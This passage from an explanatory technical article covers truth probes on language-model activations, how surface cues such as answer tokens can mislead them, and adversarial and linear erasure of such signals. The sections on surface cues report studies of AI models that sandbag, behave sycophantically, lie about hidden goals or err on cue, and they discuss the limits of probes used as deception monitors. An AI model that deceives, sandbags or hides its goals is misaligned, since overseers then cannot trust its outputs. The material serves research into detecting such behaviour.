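# Removing answer-token and other surface signals from activations before probing a language model's beliefs

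## What is a truth probe, and what does erasing a signal mean?

A truth probe is a small classifier trained on a language model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, to predict whether a statement is true or an answer is correct. These numbers are the probe's only input, so if it can separate true statements from false ones, the activations carry information about truth. AI safety researchers want such a probe because models produce false statements for reasons besides ignorance, which makes a model's output an unreliable guide to the information inside it. A working probe would provide a second source of evidence.

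A classifier will use anything that separates its training examples. If most of the true examples end in the word "Yes", that word is a decent predictor of truth. Because the activations encode the word, the probe can score well without any information about truth. Some researchers therefore try to remove the word from the activations before they train the probe. Whether that works depends a good deal on what they mean by "remove".

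### Activations, layers and probes

A language model first splits text into tokens (words, word fragments, and punctuation marks) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small neural network transforms the vector at each token (Herrmann and Levinstein, *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, 2024). An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer for one token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, so a ten-token sentence yields 320 activations, and anyone training a probe has to choose among them.

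Most researchers choose the last token, because the activation at each token can reflect only that token and the ones before it. In "The earth is round", only the activation at "round" can reflect the whole sentence. But the vector at the last token started out as the vector for that word, and traces of the word can dominate it. Marks and Tegmark (2023) found in *The Geometry of Truth* that when they took activations over the last word of a statement instead of the full stop after it, the main axes of variation sometimes grouped statements by that word. Statements ending in "China" formed a cluster whether they were true or false. When a question is followed by its answer, the last word is the answer, so the activation used to train the probe also contains answer-token identity (which answer word or letter the text contains, such as Yes or No, A or B).

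*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probe accuracy peaks in the middle layers for every model and dataset it covers.

The probe itself is usually linear. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the technique to Alain and Bengio, who trained linear classifiers on the activations of two image-recognition networks; Azaria and Mitchell applied the idea to true and false statements in 2023. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, give a typical definition. Take an activation $h$, subtract the mean activation of the training set $\mu$, form a weighted sum with weights $w$, and squash the result into the range from 0 to 1:

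$$p(\text{true}) = \sigma\big(w \cdot (h - \mu)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts $w$ until $p$ is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. This is logistic regression, and researchers call $w$ the truth direction. A faster method skips the optimisation and sets $w$ to the average activation of the true statements minus the average activation of the false ones.

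Researchers deliberately keep the probe linear because a more powerful classifier might compute the answer from other information in the activation, and its success would then reveal little about the model. This restriction doesn't seem to reduce performance much. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, logistic regression and another linear method outperformed a small neural network.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation for why a weighted sum can be enough to read off something as abstract as truth. The explanation comes from a toy model with a single layer, trained on data where true statements occur with other true statements and false with false, so that telling the two apart helps to predict later text. The model first memorised individual facts and then, over a longer stretch of training, learned to separate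 true from false linearly. Large models may learn to do this in other ways.

### Scoring a probe

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) train a probe with a standard method. They take 800 true and 800 false statements from Marks and Tegmark's data, record the activation at each statement's last token, and fit a logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They choose the layer by testing the probe on whole datasets left out of training.

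Accuracy is the share of held-out examples that fall on the right side of a threshold, usually $p = 0.5$. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that the probe ranks a random true example above a random false one; 0.5 is chance level, 1 is a perfect ranking, and 0 is a completely reversed one. The two can differ a lot. For example, if two true statements score 0.45 and 0.30 and two false ones score 0.35 and 0.10, the probe labels all four false at a threshold of 0.5, so its accuracy is 50%. But the true statement scores higher in three of the four true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Sturgeon and colleagues found that wrapping statements in chat formatting shifts all the scores, which can sharply lower accuracy at a fixed threshold without changing the ranking.

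Reported scores for truth probes are often high. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a classifier by Bürger and colleagues that reached 94% accuracy on unambiguous statements from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. But a high score on statements similar to the training data can mislead. Poulis and colleagues trained probes on simple sentences about cities ("The city of Paris is in France") and got near-perfect results from layer 4 onwards. On negated versions of these sentences, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, which means they still separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly but with the labels swapped.

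### Decodable, used, believed

Researchers often describe a truth probe's output as what the model believes. This description conflates three claims that need different evidence: that truth can be decoded from the activations, that the model uses what the probe decodes, and that the model believes the statement.

Truth is decodable if a classifier can predict it from the activations better than chance on new examples. Even this modest claim needs a text-only baseline. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) measures how well a classifier does without a language model, using only counts of short runs of characters and words in the text. On Marks and Tegmark's sentences of the form "x is larger than y" and their "smaller" counterparts, this baseline already scores 0.97 to 0.99, so a near-perfect probe there shows almost nothing about the model. Transfer to a different dataset is more informative. With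 training on those number sentences and testing on Spanish–English translations, the baseline falls to 0.49 while the published probes still reach 0.97, so the activations there must carry something about truth beyond the wording.

To test whether a model uses a direction that a probe finds, researchers change the activations along that direction and measure the effect on the model's answers. Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the activations of false translation statements in LLaMA-2-13B and measured how far the model shifted towards labelling them TRUE, on a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means as much confidence as for a true statement. A logistic-regression direction from city statements scored 0.13, while the difference-in-means direction from the same statements scored 0.77, although the two probes classify the translation statements about equally well. A probe's accuracy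 therefore doesn't show that the model uses its direction. Nor does a large effect on the model's answers show that a direction represents truth. A difference-in-means direction separating likely from unlikely endings in nonfactual text scored 0.70, even though probes trained on that text do worse than chance on some true/false datasets.

To say that a model believes something is a still stronger claim, and authors disagree about what would establish it. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict its behaviour. On that view, a probe is not necessary. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave a model 16 different prompts about the same uncertain fact, inferred a single number from some of the responses, and used it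 to predict the others. For highly capable models, these predictions had a concordance index between 0.8 and 0.95. The index extends AUROC to outcomes with more than two values.

Herrmann and Levinstein look inside the model instead, and set four requirements, each a matter of degree. The representation should be accurate where the model ought to know the answer, coherent across negation and rephrasing, uniform across subjects, and used when the model produces output. A high score on one dataset is evidence only about accuracy. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) plant facts in a model and test them in three ways: with probes, by checking whether the fact carries over to related tasks, and by checking whether it survives challenge. They also warn that a probe may distinguish planted falsehoods from genuine knowledge even if the model doesn't disbelieve the falsehoods,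 perhaps because the planted documents contain more words expressing surprise.

Most work on probes uses "belief" in a weaker sense. Sturgeon and colleagues call it an operational shorthand, and grant that their probes may track coherence or the likelihood of the text. The probe's $p$ is its best estimate of the label, not the model's own degree of confidence. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs*, an essay by two philosophers, points out that this is because training penalises the probe, not the model, for the probe's errors.

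Decodability is still interesting, because a model's activations can contain the correct answer even when its output is wrong. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" is in the prompt and to make systematic errors when the name is "Bob". Probes trained only on Alice's prompts mostly still tracked the correct answer on Bob's, and the best method recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. What such a model believes is open to debate.

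### A shortcut in four cells

A contrast pair is a yes-or-no question, such as "Is Paris in France?", written twice, once followed by Yes and once by No. Mallen and colleagues build their pairs this way, by appending each answer token to the same prompt. A text counts as true if its answer is correct. We can compare a lopsided set of 100 questions, where Yes is the correct answer to 80, with a balanced set of the same size, where Yes is correct for 50.

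| Correct answer | Text ends in | The text is | Lopsided set | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | true | 80 | 50 |
| Yes | No | false | 80 | 50 |
| No | Yes | false | 20 | 50 |
| No | No | true | 20 | 50 |

In the lopsided set, 80% of the true texts and 20% of the false ones end in Yes. A probe that reads only the token, and outputs "true" for every Yes and "false" for every No, is right only when the correct answer is Yes, which is the case for 160 of the 200 texts, or 80%. Its AUROC is also 0.8. A random true text ends in Yes and a random false one in No with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The two end in the same word with probability 0.32, and these ties count half, so the total is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8.

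The lopsided set consists entirely of contrast pairs, with equal numbers of Yes and No and of true and false. Pairing stops a probe from succeeding by reading only the question, since every question occurs once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. To rule out the token shortcut, the researcher must also make Yes the correct answer to half the questions and No to the other half. Each combination of answer and truth value then has 50 texts, and the token-only probe gets 100 out of 200, or 50%.

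Balance also limits what a linear probe can do with the correct answer and the token. Suppose the activation held only these two facts, each coded as +1 for Yes and −1 for No. A text is true when the two match. Any weighted sum of them gives the two true combinations the scores $s$ and $-s$ and the two false ones $d$ and $-d$, so the AUROC on balanced pairs is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. Accuracy can still exceed 0.5, because a threshold far off centre can get three of the four combinations right. If a linear probe ranks true texts above false ones on balanced pairs, it must be using more than a weighted sum of those two facts, possibly whether they match.

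The token is still in the activations, however, so the probe may rely on it again if the next dataset is unbalanced. Balancing the dataset also doesn't protect contrast-consistent search, a method that looks for a truth direction without truth labels, because the token perfectly separates the two halves of every pair.

### Removing a signal and checking that it has gone

Answer-token identity is an example of a nuisance signal, which is information in the activations that a probe could use but that the researcher doesn't want to measure. *Still no Lie Detector for LLMs* lists other properties that nearly coincide with truth on any dataset people can label with confidence, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. Herrmann and Levinstein recount that probes with over 80% accuracy on common facts dropped to between 40% and 60% once they added negated sentences.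 Adding negations to a dataset is easy, but some of the other properties are much harder to separate from truth, because sentences that are true but widely disbelieved tend to be ones nobody can label with confidence. The answer token is among the easiest nuisance signals to handle, since it has two values and every example carries an exact label for it.

Researchers can handle a nuisance signal in three ways. They can design the data so that the signal no longer predicts truth, as the balanced pairs do. They can train a classifier, called the adversary, to predict the signal, and train a second network, called the encoder, to rewrite the activations so that the adversary fails. This typically uses gradient reversal, which flips the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder. Or they can use linear erasure, which removes linearly readable information about the nuisance label by applying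 an affine edit (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) to the activations. LEACE is the smallest such edit that removes all of that information.

Designing the data leaves the signal in the activations but makes it useless to the probe. An adversary or a linear edit changes the activations, but usually only the copy given to the probe, so the language model's computation and answers stay the same.

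An adversary's failure to recover the signal does not prove that the signal is gone, because the encoder learned to defeat that one classifier. Researchers usually check by training a new classifier, called an attacker, on the edited activations after removal is finished. If the attacker recovers the answer token at better than chance on held-out data, some of the signal remains, which is called leakage. Chance here means the accuracy of the best constant guess, which is 50% if half the texts end in Yes but 80% if four-fifths of them do. Even if a linear attacker does no better than chance, a neural network might still recover the token.

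The four cells show why erasing the answer token can also erase information about truth. A text is true when its token matches the correct answer, so the model has to process the token to compute whether the text is true. If the model has already stored the result of that comparison by the layer where the edit is made, the result can survive the erasure. If it hasn't, complete erasure leaves only the correct answer, and no probe can recover truth from that alone. Truth and the correct answer together also reveal the token, so an edit that makes the token unrecoverable by any method must remove some of that information.

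## Do truth probes follow surface cues such as the answer token?

Erasing the answer token can also remove some information about truth, so it is worth doing only if probes rely on the token. Some probes lose nearly all their accuracy when a few telltale words are removed, while others can distinguish a lie from an honest statement with the same wording. Most of the evidence concerns wording in general, and there is less direct evidence about the answer token.

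### Taking away the revealing text

*Linear probes rely on textual evidence* tests probes for sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test), sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and bias. In ordinary test data, the text often reveals the behaviour because the system prompt asks for it or the model mentions it in its written reasoning. Researchers who evaluate text-only monitors routinely remove such passages, since otherwise the monitor only has to detect the instruction. Filtering the probes' test data in the same way lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points, depending on the setting.

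The researchers also ran a second test that needed no filter, using models trained to show the behaviour without ever putting it into words. On these models, the probes had an AUROC of 0.58 for bias, compared with 0.74 in the unfiltered evaluations, and 0.51 for sandbagging, which is close to chance, compared with 0.89.

*The Illusion of Intent* reports an even larger drop for probes that detect malicious requests. Their AUROC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 once the most predictive words were gone. Losing a cue should leave a probe at chance, which is 0.5. A score below 0.10 means the probe ranked benign texts above malicious ones in more than 90% of pairs.

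These probes detect behaviours and intentions rather than the truth of a statement. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to probing for truth. It trains probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, using 163,016 transcripts in which the context usually settles what is false. Many transcripts end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply of Yes or No. These transcripts cover all four combinations of an honest or deceptive first answer with an honest or deceptive reply, so either Yes or No can be a lie.

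They then test the probes on transcripts whose text does not reveal whether the model is lying. In one test, two fine-tuned models both deny having a particular hidden goal, and only one of them is lying. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts have the same structure, yet a probe built as a small transformer separated them with an AUROC of 0.995, which a keyword counter could not do. However, the activations come from two different sets of weights, so some difference between the models other than the lie might have helped the probe.

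A further test closed that gap by taking all the denials from a single model. But the false and honest denials then differed in wording, because the probe had to tell false denials of the model's own goal from honest denials of goals it lacked. AUROC was between 0.90 and 0.997 for five of eight models, 0.81 and 0.83 for two more, and 0.63 for a model trained to sandbag on mathematics. The probe had no real advantage over the model's own output. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie produced a median AUROC of 0.913, against 0.908 for the probe.

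Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the model may not represent itself as having the goal in that context, so the AUROC of 0.63 does not necessarily show a flaw in the probe. When they put an example of the hidden behaviour into the conversation, AUROC rose to 0.93. Something similar could explain part of the near-chance result in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*. A model trained to underperform silently may not represent that it is doing so, in which case a probe would have nothing to detect, whether or not it also relies on keywords.

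Results also depend on the type of probe. In another test, a hint led models to change their answers to multiple-choice questions that they had answered the same way ten times out of ten. The researchers kept only responses that did not mention the hint. Probes that read many tokens consistently outperformed linear probes that read one, so the best results in *Telling FIBS* don't fully apply to the single-token linear probes that are standard in work on truth.

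The scoring method in these tests also gives some protection against the answer token. The researchers append "Yes." and then "No." to the same follow-up question and subtract one probe score from the other. Suppose that the token simply adds a fixed amount $b$ to a score $s$ that otherwise depends on the transcript $x$ and the reply. The difference is then

$$[s(x,\text{Yes}) + b_{\text{Yes}}] - [s(x,\text{No}) + b_{\text{No}}] = s(x,\text{Yes}) - s(x,\text{No}) + \text{constant}.$$

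The constant is the same for every transcript, so it can't change the ranking or the AUROC. Subtraction does not cancel a token effect that varies between transcripts.

### Benchmarks whose true answers look different

A surface cue can mislead a probe only if it predicts the label in the training data. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) measured how often surface cues predict the label in common benchmarks. Their main case is TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Its current version pairs each of 790 questions with one true and one false answer. They described every answer by six features: whether it opens with a negation, how many negation words it contains, how often it hedges, its length, its average word length, and how varied its vocabulary is.

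Logistic regression on these six numbers, without the question, distinguishes true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.715. Most of this predictive power comes from negation. "No" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" in 61 true answers and no false ones, presumably because the truth about a superstition is often that nothing happens. The same six features reach an AUROC of 0.973 on HaluEval QA, where false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, but only 0.525 on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions.

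To test whether probes use these cues, Namjoo and colleagues wrote 131 new questions with the cues reversed. The false answers start with a negation, include a hedge and are longer, while the true ones are short positive assertions. Another 131 questions have naturally written answers. The probes are logistic regressions trained on TruthfulQA, using final-layer activations from nine models. Accuracy is the share of questions on which the true answer gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%. The table lists results for the six language models; the other three are text encoders.

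| Input to the classifier | Natural answers | Inverted features | Inverted features, cleaned training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six surface features only | 59.5% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.4% | 26.7% | 45.0% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 64.1% | 42.7% | 63.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 61.1% | 43.5% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 67.9% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61.1% | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 66.4% | 58.8% | 63.4% |

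The Llama probe did much worse than guessing, which is hard to explain unless it relied on the cues. But it also did much better than the surface classifier, which scored 0%, so it must have used something else too. Of the probes for all nine models, five scored below 50% and four scored between 58% and 64%.

For the last column, the researchers deleted the training pairs that most reinforced the cues, leaving 476 of the 790. Five of the nine probes improved by a statistically significant margin. Training on a random subset of the same size left the Llama probe at 24.2%, so the gain came from which pairs they deleted, not from the smaller dataset. But none of these probes was very good, even on natural answers. They use small models and average the final layer over all tokens, and a stronger probe from a middle layer might depend less on negation and length.

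### Rewording the text

Rewording also tests for surface cues, and the results conflict. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) takes an "honesty direction" from models fine-tuned on wrong answers and applies it to reworded questions. AUROC dropped from at least 0.9997 on the original wording to between 0.52 and 0.59, even when the rewording only substituted individual words. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.926 on reworded answers to questions not used to train the probe. Style differences accounted for only 5.4% of the variance in the part of the activations that separates correct from incorrect answers.

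The two tests reword different things. *The Confidence Manifold* uses templates that put a stock opening such as "To be precise" before an answer and leave the answer itself unchanged. A probe that relied on the word "nothing" would pass that test easily. So the 0.926 result rules out dependence on how an answer opens, but the probe could still depend on the words in the answer itself.

A probe can also fail on altered text because the model processes that text less well. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to true and false statements, scrambled their word order, and translated them into French and Spanish. They trained a new probe on each altered version, so no probe depended on cues from the old wording. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC on simple statements started at 0.96 or higher and fell as the text became less like the model's training data. The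 same pattern held across ten models. When the Llama model was asked directly whether the statements were true, its answers got worse even faster. Erasing a surface cue can't fix this, because the activations contain less information about truth.

### Swapping the final token

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the last token, where most truth probes take their activation. Poulis and colleagues compared truth directions trained on bare statements, which end in a full stop, with directions trained on the same statements inside the prompt "Is the following correct? … Answer:", which ends in a colon. For simple facts, the two directions were almost perpendicular in early and middle layers. Either the instruction or the change of last token might have caused this, and Poulis and colleagues ran a control that isolates the last token.

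They therefore replaced the colon with a full stop and retrained the probes. The new directions closely matched those from the colon version, especially in the later layers, where truth directions emerge. Dropping the word "Answer", which came just before the punctuation mark, had a much larger effect. The directions moved back close to those for bare statements, even though the prompt still asked whether the statement was correct.

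This is good evidence that a truth direction is not an artefact of the punctuation mark the activation comes from, but weak evidence about answer words. Within each version, every text ended in the same mark, so the mark could not help a probe tell true texts from false ones. A final Yes or No can help a probe do so, and unlike a colon, it also helps determine whether the text is true. A control for the answer token would have to vary the answer word itself.

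In the same work, the reversal on negated sentences disappears by the middle layers. At layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a direction that flips under negation explains about 38% of the variance related to truth, and a direction unaffected by negation explains about 10%. By layer 12 each explains about a third, and in later layers the second dominates. Probing deeper layers therefore helps with negation, but it can make the problem worse for answer letters.

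### Content first, letter later

To answer a multiple-choice question, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce its letter. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that these steps happen at different places. They gave four-option school science questions to Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They then trained linear probes to predict the winning option from activations at the line break after the last option and at the tokens of "Answer: (", just before the model produces its letter. The probes could predict the winning option at the line break from the middle layers, but at the answer prompt only from later layers.

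A probe on multiple-choice questions could be detecting either the content of the winning option or its letter, because the first option is normally always A, the second B, and so on. Wong and colleagues separated the two by shuffling the letters while keeping the options in order, without retraining the probes. At the line break, the probes still predicted the position of the winning option but failed to predict its new letter. Near the answer, the late-layer probes predicted the new letter almost perfectly but no longer predicted the position. The models seem to choose the content first and bind it to a letter later.

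The choice of layer and token therefore partly determines what a truth probe measures. Two probes trained on the same questions with the same labels may measure different signals, and test data with the answer letters in their usual order will not reveal the difference.

The researchers also tested whether these signals affect the model's output. They ran the model on an original question and on a version with the winning letter or content swapped. Then they took the part of the first run's activation that the probe reads and copied it into the second run. On a scale where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the original answer's score fully recovers, the effect was near 0 at the line break and above 1 at the opening bracket just before the answer. So the early content signal is easy to decode but does not control the output by itself, at least not through the part of the activation that the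 probe reads.

This experiment used two fairly small models and one question format, and the models had not yet produced the answer letter. In a contrast pair, the answer is already in the text, so its identity is available at that token from the first layer onwards. The letter's late appearance in this experiment therefore doesn't mean that a contrast-pair probe can avoid the answer token by using earlier layers.

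A similar ambiguity arises without answer letters. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, points out that a probe cannot distinguish the true answer from the prescribed one if the two always coincide in its training data. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) separates the two by instructing models to answer yes-or-no questions incorrectly.

### A probe that moved with the answer the model kept

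A model can commit to a false answer, and a probe may track the model's commitment instead of the answer's correctness. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tests this in short conversations. A model answers a trivia question, and Tran trains a linear probe on the activations over the answer's tokens to predict whether the answer is correct. Tran then freezes the probe, sends the model a follow-up message, and applies the probe to the second answer.

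With Qwen2.5-7B, 81 wrong answers were still wrong after the follow-up that simply asked for the answer again. The probe's score for these rose by an average of 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1, though a probe that tracked truth should have scored them about the same as before. The average rise was 0.32 when Tran tested the probe only on questions absent from its training data. The score also rose, by 0.64, when the user supplied the right answer and the model switched to it.

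After messages that argued for a wrong answer, the frozen probe's AUROC against correctness fell from 0.848 to 0.649. Tran also asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true" as a score. The AUROC of that score was 0.852 before the messages and 0.862 after them. Information about correctness was therefore still available from the model, but the probe detected it much less well.

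One possible explanation is that activations drift as a conversation gets longer, which would shift the scores of any frozen probe. Tran tested this by training probes on shuffled labels, and their scores hardly moved on Qwen2.5-7B. On unseen questions, the effect also appeared in Llama-3-8B, where the score rose by 0.20 after a repeated request, but it did not replicate in four other models. The score fell in two of those, Mistral-7B and Phi-4.

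Qwen2.5-7B repeated its wrong answer word for word in 67 of the 81 cases. The probe's score rose by 0.40 in those cases and by 0.32 in the 14 where the wording changed. A change in wording cannot explain the rise on the repeated answers, so removing information about the answer's words from the activations would probably leave this signal in place.

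## How does adversarial training remove a signal?

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, found that encoders keep a good deal of information their task doesn't require, so a researcher can't count on removing the answer token by training on a task that doesn't use it. They trained sentence encoders to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only past-tense examples so that tense could not help. New classifiers trained on the frozen encoders' output still told past tense from present with 78% to 83% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. Removing a signal therefore requires an explicit penalty, which the adversary provides in adversarial training.

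### Three networks and one objective

The standard recipe comes from *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues, 2015), which addresses domain adaptation. Suppose we have labelled reviews of books and want to classify unlabelled reviews of kitchen appliances. The method penalises features that reveal which type of product a review is about, to help a classifier trained on the book reviews work on the appliance reviews too. A truth probe can use the same recipe, with the answer token in place of the product type.

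An activation $h$ goes into the encoder $f$, which outputs a new vector $z = f(h)$. Two classifiers read $z$. The task classifier $c$ predicts whether the text is true, and the adversary $a$ predicts which answer token the text contains. Each has a cross-entropy loss, which is low when the classifier gives high probability to the right label. The joint objective is

$$\min_{f,\,c}\;\max_{a}\;\; L_{\text{truth}}(f,c) \;-\; \lambda\, L_{\text{token}}(f,a).$$

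The task classifier appears only in the first term and is trained to minimise its own loss. The adversary appears only in the second term and is trained to maximise it, which minimises the adversary's own loss because the term has a minus sign. The encoder appears in both terms, so it is trained to lower the truth loss and raise the token loss. Without the truth term, it could raise the token loss by mapping every activation to the same constant, as Zhao, Tian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*.

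The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the encoder is trained to raise the token loss relative to lowering the truth loss. At $\lambda = 0$ the adversary has no influence on the encoder. Very large values can ruin performance on the main task. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, used this method to hide the race, gender and age of people who wrote tweets. Their main classifier never rose above 50% accuracy when $\lambda$ was above 5.

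In a training step with learning rate $\mu$, the encoder's parameters $\theta_f$ change by

$$\theta_f \leftarrow \theta_f - \mu\left(\frac{\partial L_{\text{truth}}}{\partial \theta_f} - \lambda \frac{\partial L_{\text{token}}}{\partial \theta_f}\right).$$

Standard training software adds the gradients from all the losses, so the minus sign inside the brackets needs special handling. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) handles it with a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. On the forward pass, the layer passes $z$ to the adversary unchanged. On the backward pass, it multiplies the gradient by $-\lambda$ before the gradient reaches the encoder. The adversary's parameters get their normal gradient because the backward pass reaches them before the reversal layer. A single backward pass therefore trains the adversary to predict the token and the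 encoder to hide it.

An untrained adversary gives the encoder a noisy signal. In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues therefore raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 according to $\lambda_p = 2/(1+e^{-10p}) - 1$, where $p$ is the fraction of training completed. $\lambda$ reaches 0.46 a tenth of the way through training and 0.99 halfway through. They applied the schedule only to the encoder and trained the adversary at full weight throughout.

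After training, the researcher discards the adversary, computes $z$ for new activations, and either keeps the task classifier as the truth probe or trains a new probe on $z$.

### What a perfect adversary would guarantee

Suppose the adversary could represent any function and reached its optimum after every change to the encoder. Roy and Boddeti (2019) prove in *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* that its best output is the true probability of each label given $z$. Its loss is then the conditional entropy $H(t \mid z)$, the average uncertainty about the token $t$ that remains once we know $z$. The mutual information between the two is

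$$I(z;t) = H(t) - H(t \mid z).$$

The data fix $H(t)$, which is 1 bit if half the texts end in Yes, so raising the perfect adversary's loss is the same as lowering the mutual information $I(z;t)$. Zhao and colleagues derive this result, and *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (Moyer, Gao and colleagues, 2018) derives it differently. If the task classifier is also perfect, the encoder minimises $H(y \mid z) + \lambda I(z;t)$ up to a constant, where $y$ is the truth label.

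If $I(z;t)$ reaches zero, no classifier, linear or not, can predict the token from $z$ better than a constant guess. This guarantee is stronger than that of linear erasure. Roy and Boddeti note that both terms can reach their optimum together when the two labels are independent, as truth and token are in the balanced set of contrast pairs. When the labels are correlated, the terms conflict and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them.

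A real adversary has a limited size, so the guarantee no longer holds. Its loss can never be lower than $H(t \mid z)$ but may be much higher, so $H(t)$ minus its loss is only a lower bound on the mutual information. Training the encoder pushes this bound down but can leave the mutual information unchanged. Suppose $z$ consists of two numbers, each +1 or −1 at random, whose product is the token. A linear adversary trained with cross-entropy can do no better than output 50% every time, which gives a loss of 1 bit and looks like perfect removal. A small neural network could multiply the numbers and recover the token without error.

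Moyer and colleagues stress that adversarial training provides no upper bound on the information left, and they propose an objective that does. It penalises the encoder for letting $z$ vary from input to input, and trains a decoder to reconstruct the input from $z$ and the nuisance label. Because the decoder receives the label directly, $z$ doesn't have to encode it. They suggest that anyone who still uses an adversary train it for longer than seems necessary.

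The adversary's size relative to the probe also matters. Ganin and colleagues' theoretical guarantee about transfer requires an adversary that can represent every function the task classifier can. A linear adversary meets that condition if the truth probe is linear.

### A flipped sign

Another problem is that in practice nobody retrains the adversary to its optimum after each change to the encoder, so the encoder's updates depend on the adversary's current state.

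A toy example shows how adversarial training can go wrong. The token is $t = +1$ for Yes and $t = -1$ for No, and the activation is a single number $h = t + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. The best adversary predicts Yes when $h$ is positive. It is wrong only when the noise exceeds 1 in the direction opposite to $t$, which happens 16% of the time, so its accuracy is 84%.

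If the encoder flips the sign, so that $z = -h$, the current adversary still predicts Yes for positive numbers, and its accuracy falls to 16%. A newly trained attacker learns to predict Yes for negative numbers and scores 84% again, because the flip is reversible and destroys no information.

An adversary that scores well below chance is therefore a sign that the token is still in the activations. Zhao and colleagues account for this by measuring the absolute difference between how often the adversary answers Yes when the token is Yes and how often it answers Yes when the token is No. In the toy case, this difference is 0.68 both before and after the flip. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) also treats a classifier that is optimal at predicting the opposite label as a worst-case adversary.

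While the adversary is fixed, the objective favours flipping the signal's sign over erasing the signal. The best adversary in the toy case outputs a probability of $\sigma(2h)$ for Yes, and its average loss is about 0.51 bits. If the encoder erases the token by always outputting zero, the loss rises to 1 bit. If it flips the sign, the loss rises to about 3.4 bits, because the adversary now assigns high probability to the wrong answer. Once the adversary retrains, the loss after a flip drops back to 0.51 bits, whereas the loss after erasure stays at 1 bit.

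Whether the adversary catches up in time depends on the dynamics. Let the encoder output $z = e\,h$, where $e$ is a trainable weight, and let the adversary output $\sigma(w z)$ with its own weight $w$. When both weights are small, the adversary's loss is roughly $\ln 2 - ew/2$. With $\lambda = 1$, no truth term and very small steps, the weights follow

$$\dot e = -\tfrac{w}{2}, \qquad \dot w = \tfrac{e}{2},$$

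which describes a circle around the point where both are zero. The encoder passes through $e = 0$, where the token really is gone, and keeps going. At any other value of $e$, however small, a new attacker scores 84%, since the encoder shrinks the signal and the noise together.

Roy and Boddeti found the same behaviour in a slightly different linear game. When they held the task classifier's weight at zero, the encoder and adversary circled the solution without reaching it. *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation* (Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues, 2017) describes a related oscillation in a variant that trains the encoder on inverted labels. When the encoder reaches its optimum, the adversary "can simply flip the sign of its prediction".

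Larger networks don't necessarily circle like this, but they have no general guarantee against it. Ganin and colleagues state that their updates converge to a saddle point, where neither side can improve. Acuna, Law and colleagues (2022), in *Domain Adversarial Training*, analysed the method as a game between three networks and found that such a point need not exist. Even when a suitable local equilibrium exists nearby, gradient descent with gradient reversal is guaranteed to approach it only if the learning rate stays below a certain bound. They replaced gradient descent with Runge–Kutta solvers, which evaluate the gradient at several points before each step. This improved transfer performance by up to 3.5% with less than half the training iterations. A steadier optimiser helps the networks converge, but it doesn't enable a small adversary to detect signals too complex for it to represent.

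### Weak gradients where the token is most obvious

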